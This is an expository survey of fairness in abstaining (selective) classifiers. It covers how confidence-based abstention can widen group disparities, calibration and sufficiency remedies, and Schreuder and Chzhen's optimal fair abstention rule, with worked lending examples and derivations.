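Canetti and colleagues had a classifier abstain to make its decisions fair. Most classifiers that abstain instead follow some version of Chow's rule and leave the least certain cases undecided, regardless of group. This lowers the overall risk, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that some groups benefit much less than others, and that accuracy can even fall in the group where it was already lowest.

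### Tests on images and text

Jones and colleagues chose five datasets in which a model can do well on average by relying on a misleading clue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, blond hair is correlated with being a woman, so a model that learns to recognize blond hair partly learns to recognize women. It then does badly on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. In chest X-rays, fluid around the lung often appears with a chest tube, because doctors use tubes to drain it. A model that relies on the tube misses untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

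The models were ordinary neural networks that were not given the group each case belonged to. They abstained when the probability they gave to their answer was below a cut-off. Each group was defined by the true answer and whether the clue was present, as in "blond men". The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
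|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Sex | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | Rises slowly |

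Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The gap between the two grew from 12 percentage points to 20. Jones and colleagues got similar results when they measured confidence differently, by running the network ten times with random parts switched off and checking how much its output varied.

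### Confident mistakes

Abstaining lowers a group's accuracy when the model is more often confident about its wrong answers than about its right ones. Suppose a model gets 60 cases right and 40 wrong in a group of 100, and is confident about 20 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If it abstains on the other 50, accuracy in the group drops from 60% to 40%.

This may not show in the overall figures. Suppose the model also answers 400 cases from a second group, 340 of them correctly, and is confident about 300 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If it abstains whenever it isn't confident, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89%.

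To measure how unevenly the benefit is distributed, Jones and colleagues compare the model with a hypothetical "group-agnostic reference", which gives the same total number of right and wrong answers but spreads its abstentions evenly across groups. In the example, the model keeps 320 of its 400 right answers (80%) and 40 of its 100 wrong ones (40%), so the reference keeps those same percentages within each group.

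| Accuracy | First group | Second group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases decided | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Confident answers only | 40% | 97% | 89% |
| Group-agnostic reference | 75% | 92% | 89% |

The group-agnostic reference could not serve as a real classifier, since it requires knowing which answers are right. It is also a modest standard, because it does nothing extra for the worst group. A more generous "Robin Hood" reference picks the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the group-agnostic one, but chooses them to make the groups as equal as possible, which here would bring both to 89%. On all five datasets, the worst group did worse than it would have even under the group-agnostic reference.

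### When abstaining helps a group

The analysis by Jones and colleagues uses the *margin*, which combines how confident an answer is with whether it is right. If a binary classifier gives its answer a probability *q*, its confidence is ½ log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). This is 0 when *q* is 0.5 and about 1.1 when *q* is 0.9. The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a cut-off of τ, the classifier abstains on margins between −τ and τ, and its accuracy on the rest is:

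P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

The paper's main theorem assumes that the margins are symmetric around their mean and that the logarithm of their cumulative distribution function is concave below the mean. The second condition, called "left-log-concavity", holds for the normal distribution and many others. Under these conditions, raising the cut-off never lowers accuracy if at least half of the answers are right at full coverage, and never increases it if fewer than half are.

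The following figures are for normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Coverage with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |

The last two rows show that one group can gain proportionally less than another even when abstaining helps both. With a mean of 0.5, the risk falls from 31% to 18%, but with a mean of 1.5 it falls from 6.7% to 0.9%. Jones and colleagues prove that if the worst group's margins have the same log-concave distribution as everyone else's, but shifted downwards, the worst group never does better than under the group-agnostic reference at any cut-off. This is roughly the situation in the X-ray data.

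The main theorem fits CelebA, where the model classified fewer than half of the worst group correctly. It does not explain Waterbirds or the X-rays, where accuracy in the worst group started above 50%, rose and then fell. The margins in those two datasets are lopsided, with a long tail of confident mistakes. The group of 100 above must also violate the theorem's conditions, since its accuracy starts at 60% and then falls.

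The worst group can match the reference at every cut-off only if it has many doubtful cases. A classifier first abstains on cases with margins near 0, where about half of its answers are wrong. If accuracy is above 50% in both the worst group and the rest, the share of cases near 0 in the worst group, divided by the share in the rest, must be at least the ratio of their risks. With risks of 40% and 10%, the worst group would need at least four times as large a share of these cases. Jones and colleagues found in simulations that this rarely happens.

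### Two ways to train a better model

The first remedy is to make accuracy more equal across groups before the classifier abstains. Jones and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimize the average loss in the group where it is highest, rather than the average over all cases. This requires knowing each case's group during training, but not afterwards. Abstaining then raised accuracy in the worst group on all five datasets, at about the same rate as the reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Accuracy dropped in two MultiNLI groups at very low coverage, but Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples in those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled.

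*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) proposes the other remedy, which is to make the model's confidence mean the same thing in every group. "Sufficiency" requires that a person's group give no further information about the true label once the features the model has learned are known. A model that meets this condition can produce a score that is calibrated within groups. Lee and colleagues prove that with such a score, raising the confidence cut-off never lowers accuracy or PPV in any group, because the least confident answers are then the most likely to be wrong in every group.

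The training method for such a model fits a separate predictor for each group on the features the network has learned. If the predictor for a person's own group does better than one for a randomly chosen group, group membership still carries information, and the training objective adds a penalty.

They compared this method with ordinary training and group DRO. The table shows accuracy and the gap in PPV between two groups, each averaged over all levels of coverage.

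| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: group DRO | Accuracy: sufficiency | PPV gap: ordinary | PPV gap: group DRO | PPV gap: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 93.1% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 22.0 | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| CelebA | 85.2% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| CivilComments | 88.8% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CheXpert-device | 92.9% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 3.1 |

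The sufficiency method had the smallest gap on every dataset. The large gap in the census data is partly artificial, because Lee and colleagues removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. Closing that gap lowered average accuracy by more than four points.

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the idea to models that predict a number. If the features are sufficient and the model predicts the average outcome, abstaining where outcomes vary most reduces the mean squared error in every group as coverage falls.

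### What calibration does not prevent

The theorem guarantees that PPV will not fall in any group, but the gap between groups can still grow. Suppose half of the positive decisions in each group have a score of 0.6. The other half have a score of 0.95 in one group and 0.75 in the other. The PPVs are 77.5% and 67.5%. If the classifier abstains on everyone who scores 0.6, the PPVs rise to 95% and 75%, and the gap doubles. Lee and colleagues expect gaps to shrink in practice because PPV in the best group soon approaches 100%, but the other group can catch up only if it has high scores too.

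Calibration also doesn't protect the groups that Jones and colleagues studied, which depend on the true answer. Accuracy among blond men is the share of blond men whom the model calls blond, or 1 − FNR for men. Abstaining can raise the FNR even when every probability is correct. Suppose the lender's applicants have calibrated scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Group A has 200, 400 and 400 people at these scores, and group B has 400, 400 and 200. The lender first decides every case with a cut-off of 0.5, then abstains on everyone who scores 0.6.

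| | A, all decided | B, all decided | A, with abstention | B, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 22% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| FNR | 3.2% | 8.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| FPR | 52.6% | 33.3% | 18.2% | 5.3% |

The risk falls by the same amount in both groups, but the gap in FNR more than doubles. Abstaining removes good borrowers who would have got a loan but still refuses those with a score of 0.1, and B has twice as many of these as A. The gap in FPR, however, shrinks from 19 points to 13. Whether abstaining widens the gap between groups therefore depends partly on which gap one measures, which matters when comparing the later experiments.

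### Abstaining when retrained models disagree

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a different kind of uncertainty. They train 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and see how often the models agree about each person. Their measure, "self-consistency", is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, give the same answer. If *B*₀ models say no and *B*₁ say yes, out of *B* in total, it equals

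1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁/(*B*(*B* − 1))

In the main experiments, the system abstains when this value is below 0.75, so it makes a prediction only if at least 87 of the 101 models agree. In the COMPAS data, the models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of defendants, so the predictions for those defendants depend almost entirely on which resample a model was trained on.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most common benchmarks are close to fair once one averages over many models, even without any method for improving fairness. Abstaining made the decided cases more accurate, and had mixed effects on the gaps between groups, most of which were already small:

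- In the 1994 census data, the gap in FNR between men and women fell from 6.3 to 4.1 points. The error rate fell from 17% to 8%, and it would have been close to 40% on the undecided cases.
- In New York mortgage data from 2017, the gap in FNR between Hispanic and other applicants rose from 0.7 to 1.1 points.
- For COMPAS, the gap in FPR between white and non-white defendants rose from 2.1 to 3.0 points.

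These small gaps are misleading, however. In one COMPAS experiment, Cooper and colleagues report an FPR of 17.3%, an FNR of 19.3% and an error rate of 36.6%, which is the sum of the two. Under the usual definitions, the error rate is a weighted average of FPR and FNR, so it must lie between them. The reported FPR and FNR make sense only as shares of all defendants, although Cooper and colleagues define the rates in the usual way.

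The difference is large. In that experiment, the gaps between white and non-white defendants were 2 points for false positives and 1 point for false negatives. If about half of the non-white defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, roughly as in ProPublica's data, the gaps in the usual FPR and FNR were about 10 and 13 points. In the census data, the gap reverses. The models wrongly classified 11.6% of all men and 5.3% of all women as low earners, but with Zhao and Gordon's base rates of 31% and 11%, they missed about 37% of high-earning men and 48% of high-earning women. The claim that the benchmarks are nearly fair is therefore much weaker than it looks, though the evidence that many individual predictions are arbitrary is unaffected.

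### The FairlyUncertain benchmark

Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, compared several ways of abstaining on five datasets, including COMPAS and census income. Abstaining on uncertain cases reliably lowered the error rate. Its effect on demographic parity and equalized odds was erratic, and looked much like the effect of abstaining at random. These are some of their results for predicting income from recent census data:

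| Method | Coverage | Error rate | Gap in positive decisions | Gap in FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every case | 100% | 22% | 18 points | 17 points |
| Group thresholds for demographic parity | 100% | 23% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Abstain at random | 88% | 22% | 17 points | 15 points |
| Abstain when models disagree | 89% | 19% | 19 points | 15 points |
| Abstain when the probability is near 0.5 | 83% | 18% | 19 points | 15 points |

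Rosenblatt and Witter say this seems to contradict Cooper and colleagues. Much of the contradiction disappears once the error rates use the same denominators, because the gaps on these benchmarks were larger than they seemed. Rosenblatt and Witter also put more weight on demographic parity, and there is no particular reason to expect abstaining on doubtful cases to improve it. If one group has more high earners, it will usually have more confident predictions of high income too.

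They also criticize self-consistency as a measure of uncertainty. Changing the maximum depth of the decision trees drastically changed self-consistency for some people but barely affected accuracy. Models can also agree when the outcome is uncertain. With enough training data, all 101 models might predict that a person with a 55% chance of repaying will repay, though that prediction has a 45% chance of being wrong.

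### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* provides the clearest recent confirmation of Jones and colleagues' finding. It tested abstention based only on uncertainty, at 80% coverage. On census income data, abstention raised a random forest's accuracy from 78% to 83%. But it lowered the false negative rate only for white men and raised it for other groups, and the gap in this rate between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points. Gaps also grew on criminal records from Wisconsin, though by less. The reason may be the same as in the lender's example. In a group with few high earners, most confident predictions are of low income, so many of the high earners who still get a decision are wrongly classified as low earners.

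Rosenblatt and Witter found no such widening in similar census data. They compared one privileged group with one disadvantaged group, while the 2025 test measured the largest gap among six combinations of race and sex. A comparison of two large groups can easily miss a harm concentrated in one small group. Rosenblatt and Witter's classifiers also abstained on a smaller share of cases.

Other recent work looks at how often the classifier abstains in each group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. When the models abstained on 20% of cases overall, the rate for each gender was between 19% and 22%. The rate varied more by age, from 15% to 18% in school years 5 to 8 and from 22% to 29% in years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Cooper and colleagues had found a wider gap in the census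 data, where their system abstained on 28% of men and 11% of women.

Small groups are at particular risk because, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out, a model with few examples of a group has less basis for confidence. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) that a model can be calibrated for the whole population but not within each group. Some people may then have scores near 0.5 because the model fits their group badly, even though their outcomes are no harder to predict than anyone else's.

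Limiting the error rate in each group does not solve this. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets a separate confidence cut-off for each group to keep every group's error rate below a common limit, such as 10%. Groups in which the model makes more mistakes then get fewer answers. If 90% of cases in one group but only 50% in another are predictable enough to meet the limit, the classifier must abstain on half of the second group to give both groups the same accuracy.

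## Schreuder and Chzhen's optimal abstaining classifier, 2021

Abstaining whenever confidence is low can leave some groups worse off, as Jones and colleagues found. To address this, *Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) proposed a classifier that abstains on a fixed share of each group and satisfies demographic parity among the cases it decides. Schreuder and Chzhen proved which classifier of this kind has the lowest risk and gave an algorithm that builds it from any trained score. They also claim that a moderate abstention rate makes it possible to "bypass" the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but this depends on comparing the result with a classifier that decides every case.

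### The problem

For each group, the organisation using the classifier first chooses α, the share of the group that the classifier must decide, so the abstention rate is 1 − α. If the lender in the running example sets α at 0.9 for group A and 0.8 for group B, 100 applicants from A and 200 from B go to a reviewer. Among the decided cases, each group must receive positive decisions at the same rate. Schreuder and Chzhen look for the classifier that meets both conditions with the lowest risk, which they also measure among decided cases only.

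Unlike Chow, Schreuder and Chzhen do not set a penalty for each abstention, because it is hard to predict how many cases a given penalty will leave undecided. Denis and Hebiri (2015), in *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning*, had made the same argument for classifiers with no fairness requirement. Setting a separate abstention share for each group also lets an organisation send more people from a disadvantaged group to human reviewers, which helps only if the reviewers are accurate and fair.

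Fixing the shares also simplifies the mathematics. Risk is the number of wrong decisions divided by the total number of decisions, and changing who gets a decision normally affects both. Here the total is constant, so the classifier only has to minimize the number of wrong decisions. The rate of positive decisions in each group also has a constant denominator.

### The best rule

Let η be the true probability that a person is positive, given the person's features and group. Theorem 3.2 in Schreuder and Chzhen's paper is easiest to understand as a choice between three options, each with a price:

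- A negative decision costs η, the probability that it is wrong.
- A positive decision costs 1 − η + 2*c*, which is the probability that it is wrong plus an adjustment for fairness.
- Abstaining costs *d*.

The classifier picks the option with the lowest loss. Each group has its own *c* and *d*. The values of *c* make the groups' rates of positive decisions equal, so *c* is above zero in a group that would otherwise get too many positive decisions and below zero in a group that would get too few. The values of *d* make the classifier abstain on the required share of each group.

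The two decisions have equal loss when η = 1/2 + *c*, which is the group's threshold. Abstaining has the lowest loss when η is between *d* and 1 + 2*c* − *d*, an interval centered on the threshold.

Suppose a different lender has two groups of equal size, with scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The scores are the true probabilities, and the lender must make a decision for 75% of each group. The best rule has *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5 in A, and *c* = −0.1 and *d* = 0.3 in B.

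| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Refuse | Abstain |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Abstain | Approve |
| Above 0.7 | Approve | Approve |

In each group, the lender approves 37.5% of applicants, refuses 37.5% and leaves 25% undecided. An applicant with a score of 0.6 has to wait for a reviewer if they are in group A but gets a loan immediately if they are in group B, so the rule raises the same legal problem as using a different threshold for each group. Canetti and colleagues also used two cut-offs per group, but chose them to equalize PPV and NPV rather than the rates of positive decisions.

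### Deriving the strip

Schreuder and Chzhen state the theorem using Lagrange multipliers, which are numbers that act as prices for breaking a constraint. Each group *s* has a multiplier λₛ for its share of decided cases and a multiplier γₛ for fairness. Let *p*ₛ be the group's share of the population, ᾱ the share of the whole population that the classifier decides, and Γ the sum of all the γₛ. The classifier abstains when *G* is zero or less, where

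*G* = |*p*ₛ/(2ᾱ) × (1 − 2η − Γ) + γₛ/(2αₛ)| − *p*ₛ/(2ᾱ) × (1 − Γ) − γₛ/(2αₛ) − λₛ

Otherwise it gives a positive decision if η is at least 1/2 + *c*ₛ, where

*c*ₛ = 1/2 × (ᾱγₛ/(αₛ*p*ₛ) − Γ)

Using *c*ₛ to simplify *G* gives

*G* = (*p*ₛ/ᾱ) × (|η − (1/2 + *c*ₛ)| − (1/2 + *c*ₛ)) − λₛ

The classifier therefore abstains when

|η − (1/2 + *c*ₛ)| ≤ 1/2 + *c*ₛ + ᾱλₛ/*p*ₛ

The left side is the distance between the score and the group's threshold, and the right side is half the width of the strip. The fairness multipliers determine the strip's centre, and both kinds of multiplier determine its width. The penalty for abstaining, *d*ₛ, equals −ᾱλₛ/*p*ₛ.

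Schreuder and Chzhen's formula for the strip leaves out a factor of 1/2. It puts the centre at 1 − Γ + ᾱγₛ/(αₛ*p*ₛ), which equals 1 + 2*c*ₛ, twice the correct value. With no fairness constraint, the centre would be at a score of 1, so the classifier would abstain on people who are almost certain to be positive. The mistake does not affect their algorithm, which uses *G* itself.

Without the fairness constraint, every γₛ is zero, so *c*ₛ is zero and the strip runs from *d*ₛ to 1 − *d*ₛ. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of *d*ₛ. The penalty can still differ between groups because the organisation fixes a share for each. If it fixes only the overall share, the penalty is the same for everyone, and the rule becomes the one Denis and Hebiri proved optimal for a fixed coverage.

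If the classifier has to decide every case, the strip disappears and only the group thresholds remain, which are the ones Menon and Williamson found for demographic parity. Menon and Williamson's formula also gives the centres of the strips when there are two groups with equal abstention rates. If the rates differ, the formula uses each group's share of the decided cases instead of its share of the population.

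### The lender's error rate as abstention increases

In the running example, A has 500 high scorers and B has 200, so demographic parity without abstention requires 300 decisions that go against the score. Each of these has an 80% chance of being wrong instead of 20%.

The best way to use abstention is to leave high scorers in A and low scorers in B undecided. If the lender abstains on 100 people in each group, 400 high scorers remain in A and 200 in B. The difference is now 200, so the lender has to make only 200 decisions that go against the score.

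| Undecided in each group | Decisions against the score | Decided cases | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 2,000 | 580 | 29% |
| 10% | 200 | 1,800 | 480 | 26.7% |
| 20% | 100 | 1,600 | 380 | 23.75% |
| 30% | 0 | 1,400 | 280 | 20% |

At 30%, the lender makes the same decisions as under Canetti and colleagues' method of matching the score distributions. More abstention would not lower the error rate further, because each remaining decision has a 20% chance of being wrong.

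The lender's error rate also depends on how it divides abstentions between the groups. Suppose it leaves 200 applicants in A undecided and none in B, instead of 100 in each. A then has 300 high scorers among 800 decided cases, and refusing 140 of them brings its approval rate down to 20%, the same as in B. The lender now makes 140 decisions against the score instead of 200, and its error rate falls from 26.7% to 24.7%. Schreuder and Chzhen treat each group's abstention share as given and leave the choice to people who know the application.

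This lender must abstain often to return to its original error rate because none of its applicants have scores near 0.5. The lender with evenly spread scores needs to abstain much less. Without a fairness requirement, it uses a cut-off of 0.5 and has an error rate of 28.75%. Demographic parity moves the cut-offs to 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, which raises the error rate only to 30%. About half of the decisions near the new cut-offs are wrong, so abstaining there removes many errors. The error rate returns to 28.75% when the lender abstains on 6.25% of each group.

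### The algorithm

The true probabilities and the multipliers are unknown in practice, so the algorithm estimates them in stages:

1. Train a score on labelled data, using any method.
2. Collect a new sample of people from each group, recording their features but not their outcomes, and calculate their scores.
3. Add a small random number between 0 and σ to each score, to break ties.
4. Find the multipliers that fit this sample, and use them with the score to decide new cases.

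The samples do not have to reflect the groups' sizes in the population. An organisation can sample as many people from a small group as from a large one, which is easier when it does not have to wait for their outcomes.

The random numbers are necessary because the theorem assumes that no score is shared by a sizeable part of a group. The running example violates this assumption. At a 10% abstention rate, the strip in A shrinks to the single score of 0.8, where approving, refusing and abstaining are equally good, so the rule does not determine how to treat each of the 500 high scorers. Adding small random numbers to their scores puts them in order, and the classifier can then refuse those at the bottom, abstain on those in the middle and approve those at the top. For abstention without a fairness constraint, *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) derives the best classifier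 for any distribution, without this assumption.

To find the multipliers, the algorithm minimizes the sum of λₛαₛ over the groups, plus each group's average value of *G* in the sample, with negative values of *G* counted as zero. Apart from a scale factor, *G* is the penalty for abstaining minus the penalty for whichever decision has the lower penalty, so it measures the gain from deciding a case.

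Schreuder and Chzhen turn this into a linear program, a type of optimization problem that existing software can solve quickly. Each person in the sample adds one variable and two linear inequalities, one for each possible decision. With two groups and 10,000 people in total, the program has 10,004 variables and 20,000 inequalities, and at most 60,000 of its roughly 200 million coefficients are nonzero. Solving such a program takes little time compared with training the score.

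### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees on abstention and fairness do not need labels, because anyone can count how many people in a group were approved, refused or left undecided without knowing who would have repaid. This is an advantage of demographic parity over equalized odds, which would require knowing, or at least estimating, which of the approved people would default.

These two guarantees hold even if the score is poor. If the lender's score were a random number unrelated to the applicant, the algorithm could still leave 10% of each group undecided and approve the same share of the rest. The decisions would satisfy demographic parity but be useless.

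The possible deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of unlabeled people in a group, so halving the deviations takes four times as many people. With two groups of 10,000 unlabeled people each, Schreuder and Chzhen's formula guarantees with 95% confidence that each abstention rate is within about 2.4 percentage points of its target.

The fairness guarantee is much weaker. If the classifier decides 90% of cases, the same samples guarantee only that each group's rate of positive decisions is within 30 percentage points of the overall rate. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one point would take about 9 million people per group. The bound is therefore not very informative for samples of ordinary size, though bounds of this type are usually far too pessimistic.

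The risk guarantee limits how much the classifier's risk can exceed that of the best classifier with the same abstention rates and demographic parity. The limit is 3/ᾱ times the average absolute error of the score, plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. If the score is off by 2 points on average and the classifier decides 90% of cases, the first term is 6.7 points. Reducing this term requires a better score, not more unlabeled data.

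An error in the score does not always change the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which of three ranges a probability falls in. With a penalty of 0.2, it makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. The same is true of Schreuder and Chzhen's rule, so an error matters most for people whose scores are near the edge of a strip.

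### A more general method from 2025

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) extends this approach to any number of classes and many other constraints, including equalized odds, a limit on the abstention rate, and a limit on how many decisions may differ from those of an older model. When a person's group is unknown at decision time, the method can estimate it from other features.

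Each constraint again has a penalty, which the method adds to the probability of error to get a loss for each option. The classifier then chooses an option at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × loss), where β is a number set in advance. The larger β is, the more often it picks the option with the lowest loss. Options with equal losses are equally likely, so the method does not need to add random numbers to the scores.

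If the multipliers are exactly right, this randomness raises the risk by at most log(*m*)/β, where *m* is the number of options. A binary classifier that can abstain has three options, so with β = 100 the increase is at most 1.1 percentage points. The guarantee on the constraints has an extra term for any constraint that depends on estimated probabilities. Under equalized odds, for example, a poor estimate of who will repay can now lead to unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones.

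Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on census incomes and on crime rates in American communities. With limits on abstention between 1.25% and 20%, it performed about as well as Denis and Hebiri's method, which is designed only for abstention. They tested demographic parity separately, so these experiments do not show how well the method handles both constraints at once.

### Experiments on census and credit data

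Schreuder and Chzhen tested their algorithm on two standard datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. Adult, the 1994 census data that Zhao and Gordon also used to predict high incomes, has about 48,000 records. German has 1,000 bank customers, and the task is to predict which of them are good credit risks.

Schreuder and Chzhen used 60% of each dataset to train a score, 20% without labels to find the multipliers, and 20% to test the result. The scores came from logistic regression and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They tried 20 abstention rates between 1% and 20%, each the same for men and women, and plotted the results of 20 repetitions.

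On the Adult dataset, the algorithm abstained at close to the required rates and brought the rates of positive decisions for men and women close together. Both overall and within each sex, it was as accurate at fairly low abstention rates as the original classifier, which decided every case, and more accurate at higher rates.

On the German dataset, abstaining on 1% of cases matched the original accuracy while making the decisions much fairer, although the results varied more between repetitions. Abstention can't explain much of this, because the test set has only 200 people. A 1% rate leaves about two of them undecided, which can change accuracy by at most about one percentage point. So either demographic parity reduced accuracy very little on this dataset, or the reduction was too small to detect with so few people.

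In the experiments on Adult, the classifier without the added random numbers missed its targets when it was supposed to abstain more often, because a random forest gives many people exactly the same score. Adding random numbers of up to 0.001 fixed the problem and hardly affected accuracy.

### Does abstention bypass the trade-off?

Schreuder and Chzhen compare a fair classifier that abstains with an unconstrained classifier that decides every case. The two differ in both fairness and abstention, and abstaining improves accuracy even without a fairness constraint. Denis and Hebiri proved that, if the probabilities are correct, the lowest possible risk never rises as the abstention rate increases. In one of their examples, two equally common classes each have normally distributed features. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of 15.9% when the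 classifier decides every case and just under 10% when it abstains on a fifth of them.

To measure how much accuracy is lost to fairness, one should therefore compare the fair classifier with the best unconstrained classifier that has the same abstention rate in each group. The unconstrained classifier is always at least as accurate, because the fair classifier is one of the candidates it is chosen from.

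For the lender in the running example, the unconstrained error rate is 20% at every abstention rate, so the accuracy lost to fairness among decided cases falls from 9 percentage points with no abstention to 6.7, 3.75 and finally zero at 30% abstention. But 600 applicants are then waiting for a reviewer, so some of the burden has shifted to them and to the reviewer.

For the lender with evenly spread scores, the cost does not shrink at all.

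| Undecided in each group | Error rate with demographic parity | Error rate without it | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 28.75% | 1.25 points |
| 6.25% | 28.75% | 27.4% | 1.3 points |
| 25% | 25% | 23.3% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 20% | 17.5% | 2.5 points |

With 6.25% of applicants undecided, the fair classifier is as accurate as the original one, so by Schreuder and Chzhen's comparison the lender has bypassed the trade-off. But abstaining lowers both classifiers' error rates by nearly the same amount. Throughout the table, demographic parity adds 12.5 expected errors for every 1,000 applicants. The gap between the error rates rises in percentage points because these errors are spread over fewer decisions.

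Abstention may also fail to recover the original accuracy. Deciding fewer cases can recover it only if both groups include people who are clearly positive and people who are clearly negative, but Schreuder and Chzhen write as though it always can. If everyone in A has a score of 0.9 and everyone in B has a score of 0.1, an unconstrained classifier is wrong 10% of the time. If the groups are the same size and have equal abstention rates, demographic parity raises this to 50%, however many people the classifier leaves undecided.

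The experiments on Adult and German do not include the unconstrained classifier with abstention, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from abstention alone. Rosenblatt and Witter's results on newer census data suggest that abstention could account for most of it, since demographic parity added only about one point of error there, while abstaining on uncertain cases removed about four.

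An organisation that already uses a classifier can use Schreuder and Chzhen's comparison to find out whether it can make its automated decisions fairer without making them less accurate, and how many reviewers this would take. It can measure how much accuracy it is giving up for fairness by rerunning the same linear program with the fairness multipliers set to zero and comparing the error rates on labelled test data.

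## Abstaining without loss to any group, and abstaining on unfair predictions, 2024 to 2026

Schreuder and Chzhen's classifier minimizes the overall risk, so one group can lose accuracy while the average improves. In *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by limiting each group's error rate. Two other recent methods abstain for different reasons. One abstains on predictions that look unfair compared with the outcomes of similar people, and the other abstains when people with identical features have had mixed outcomes.

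### An error limit for each group

Yin and colleagues call their method FAN (Fair Abstention classifier with No harm). It starts from a classifier that decides every case. For each person in the training data, an integer program, which is an optimization problem with whole-number variables, chooses whether to keep the classifier's decision, reverse it or abstain. The program minimizes the number of wrong decisions under three limits:

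- The gap between groups, measured by demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, can be at most ε.
- Each group's abstention rate can be at most δ, which may differ between groups.
- Each group's error rate among decided cases can be no higher than the original classifier's. This is the "no harm" requirement, which the user can loosen or tighten.

Abstention alone often cannot meet all three. Suppose a classifier approves 30% of one group and 70% of another, the permitted gap is 10 points, and the program may abstain on 10% of each group. Abstaining only on approvals in the second group lowers its rate to 60%. To reach 40%, the program then has to turn approvals into rejections for another 20% of the group.

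FAN calculates these rates as shares of the whole group, including people on whom it abstains. If the program abstains on someone the classifier would have approved, the abstention counts as a refusal in the demographic parity measure but not as an error. The gap can reopen when a reviewer approves some of these people.

The program needs the true outcomes, which nobody has for new applicants. Yin and colleagues therefore train two neural networks to imitate its choices, one for abstaining and one for reversing decisions. The program treats people with the same group, outcome and original decision as interchangeable, so its choice among them is arbitrary. Before training the networks, the method reassigns the choices within each such set by confidence score. It abstains on the people with the lowest scores, reverses the decisions for those with the next lowest and keeps the original decisions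 for the rest.

### The least abstention that demographic parity requires

Theorem 4.1 gives the smallest abstention limit at which the program has a solution under demographic parity. Let *g* be the gap in base rates, *e*₁ the permitted error rate in the group with the higher base rate, and *e*₂ the permitted error rate in the other group. The first group's limit must be at least

δ = 1 − (1 + ε + *e*₂ − *g*)/(1 − *e*₁)

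Only one of the two groups ever needs abstention. In Yin and colleagues' example, the base rates differ by 0.3, both error rates are 0.1 and the permitted disparity is 0.05, so the limit on that group's abstention rate must be at least 1 − 0.85/0.9, or 5.6%.

Suppose the base rates are 60% and 30%. The program can use all of its permitted errors to narrow the gap, refusing truly positive people who make up 10% of the first group and approving truly negative people who make up 10% of the second. The rates of positive decisions are then 50% and 40%, still 5 points too far apart. The program can remove this excess by abstaining on truly positive people in the first group. Each abstention removes one approval but also reduces the permitted errors by 0.1, because there is one fewer decided case. The net reduction in approvals is therefore 0.9 per abstention, so the program needs to abstain on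 5/0.9, or about 5.6, of every 100 people in the first group.

The formula also equals (*g* − *e*₁ − *e*₂ − ε)/(1 − *e*₁). Abstention is therefore necessary only when the gap in base rates is larger than the sum of the two permitted error rates and ε. This condition is closely related to Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the sum of the two error rates.

### Why the theorem does not apply to new people

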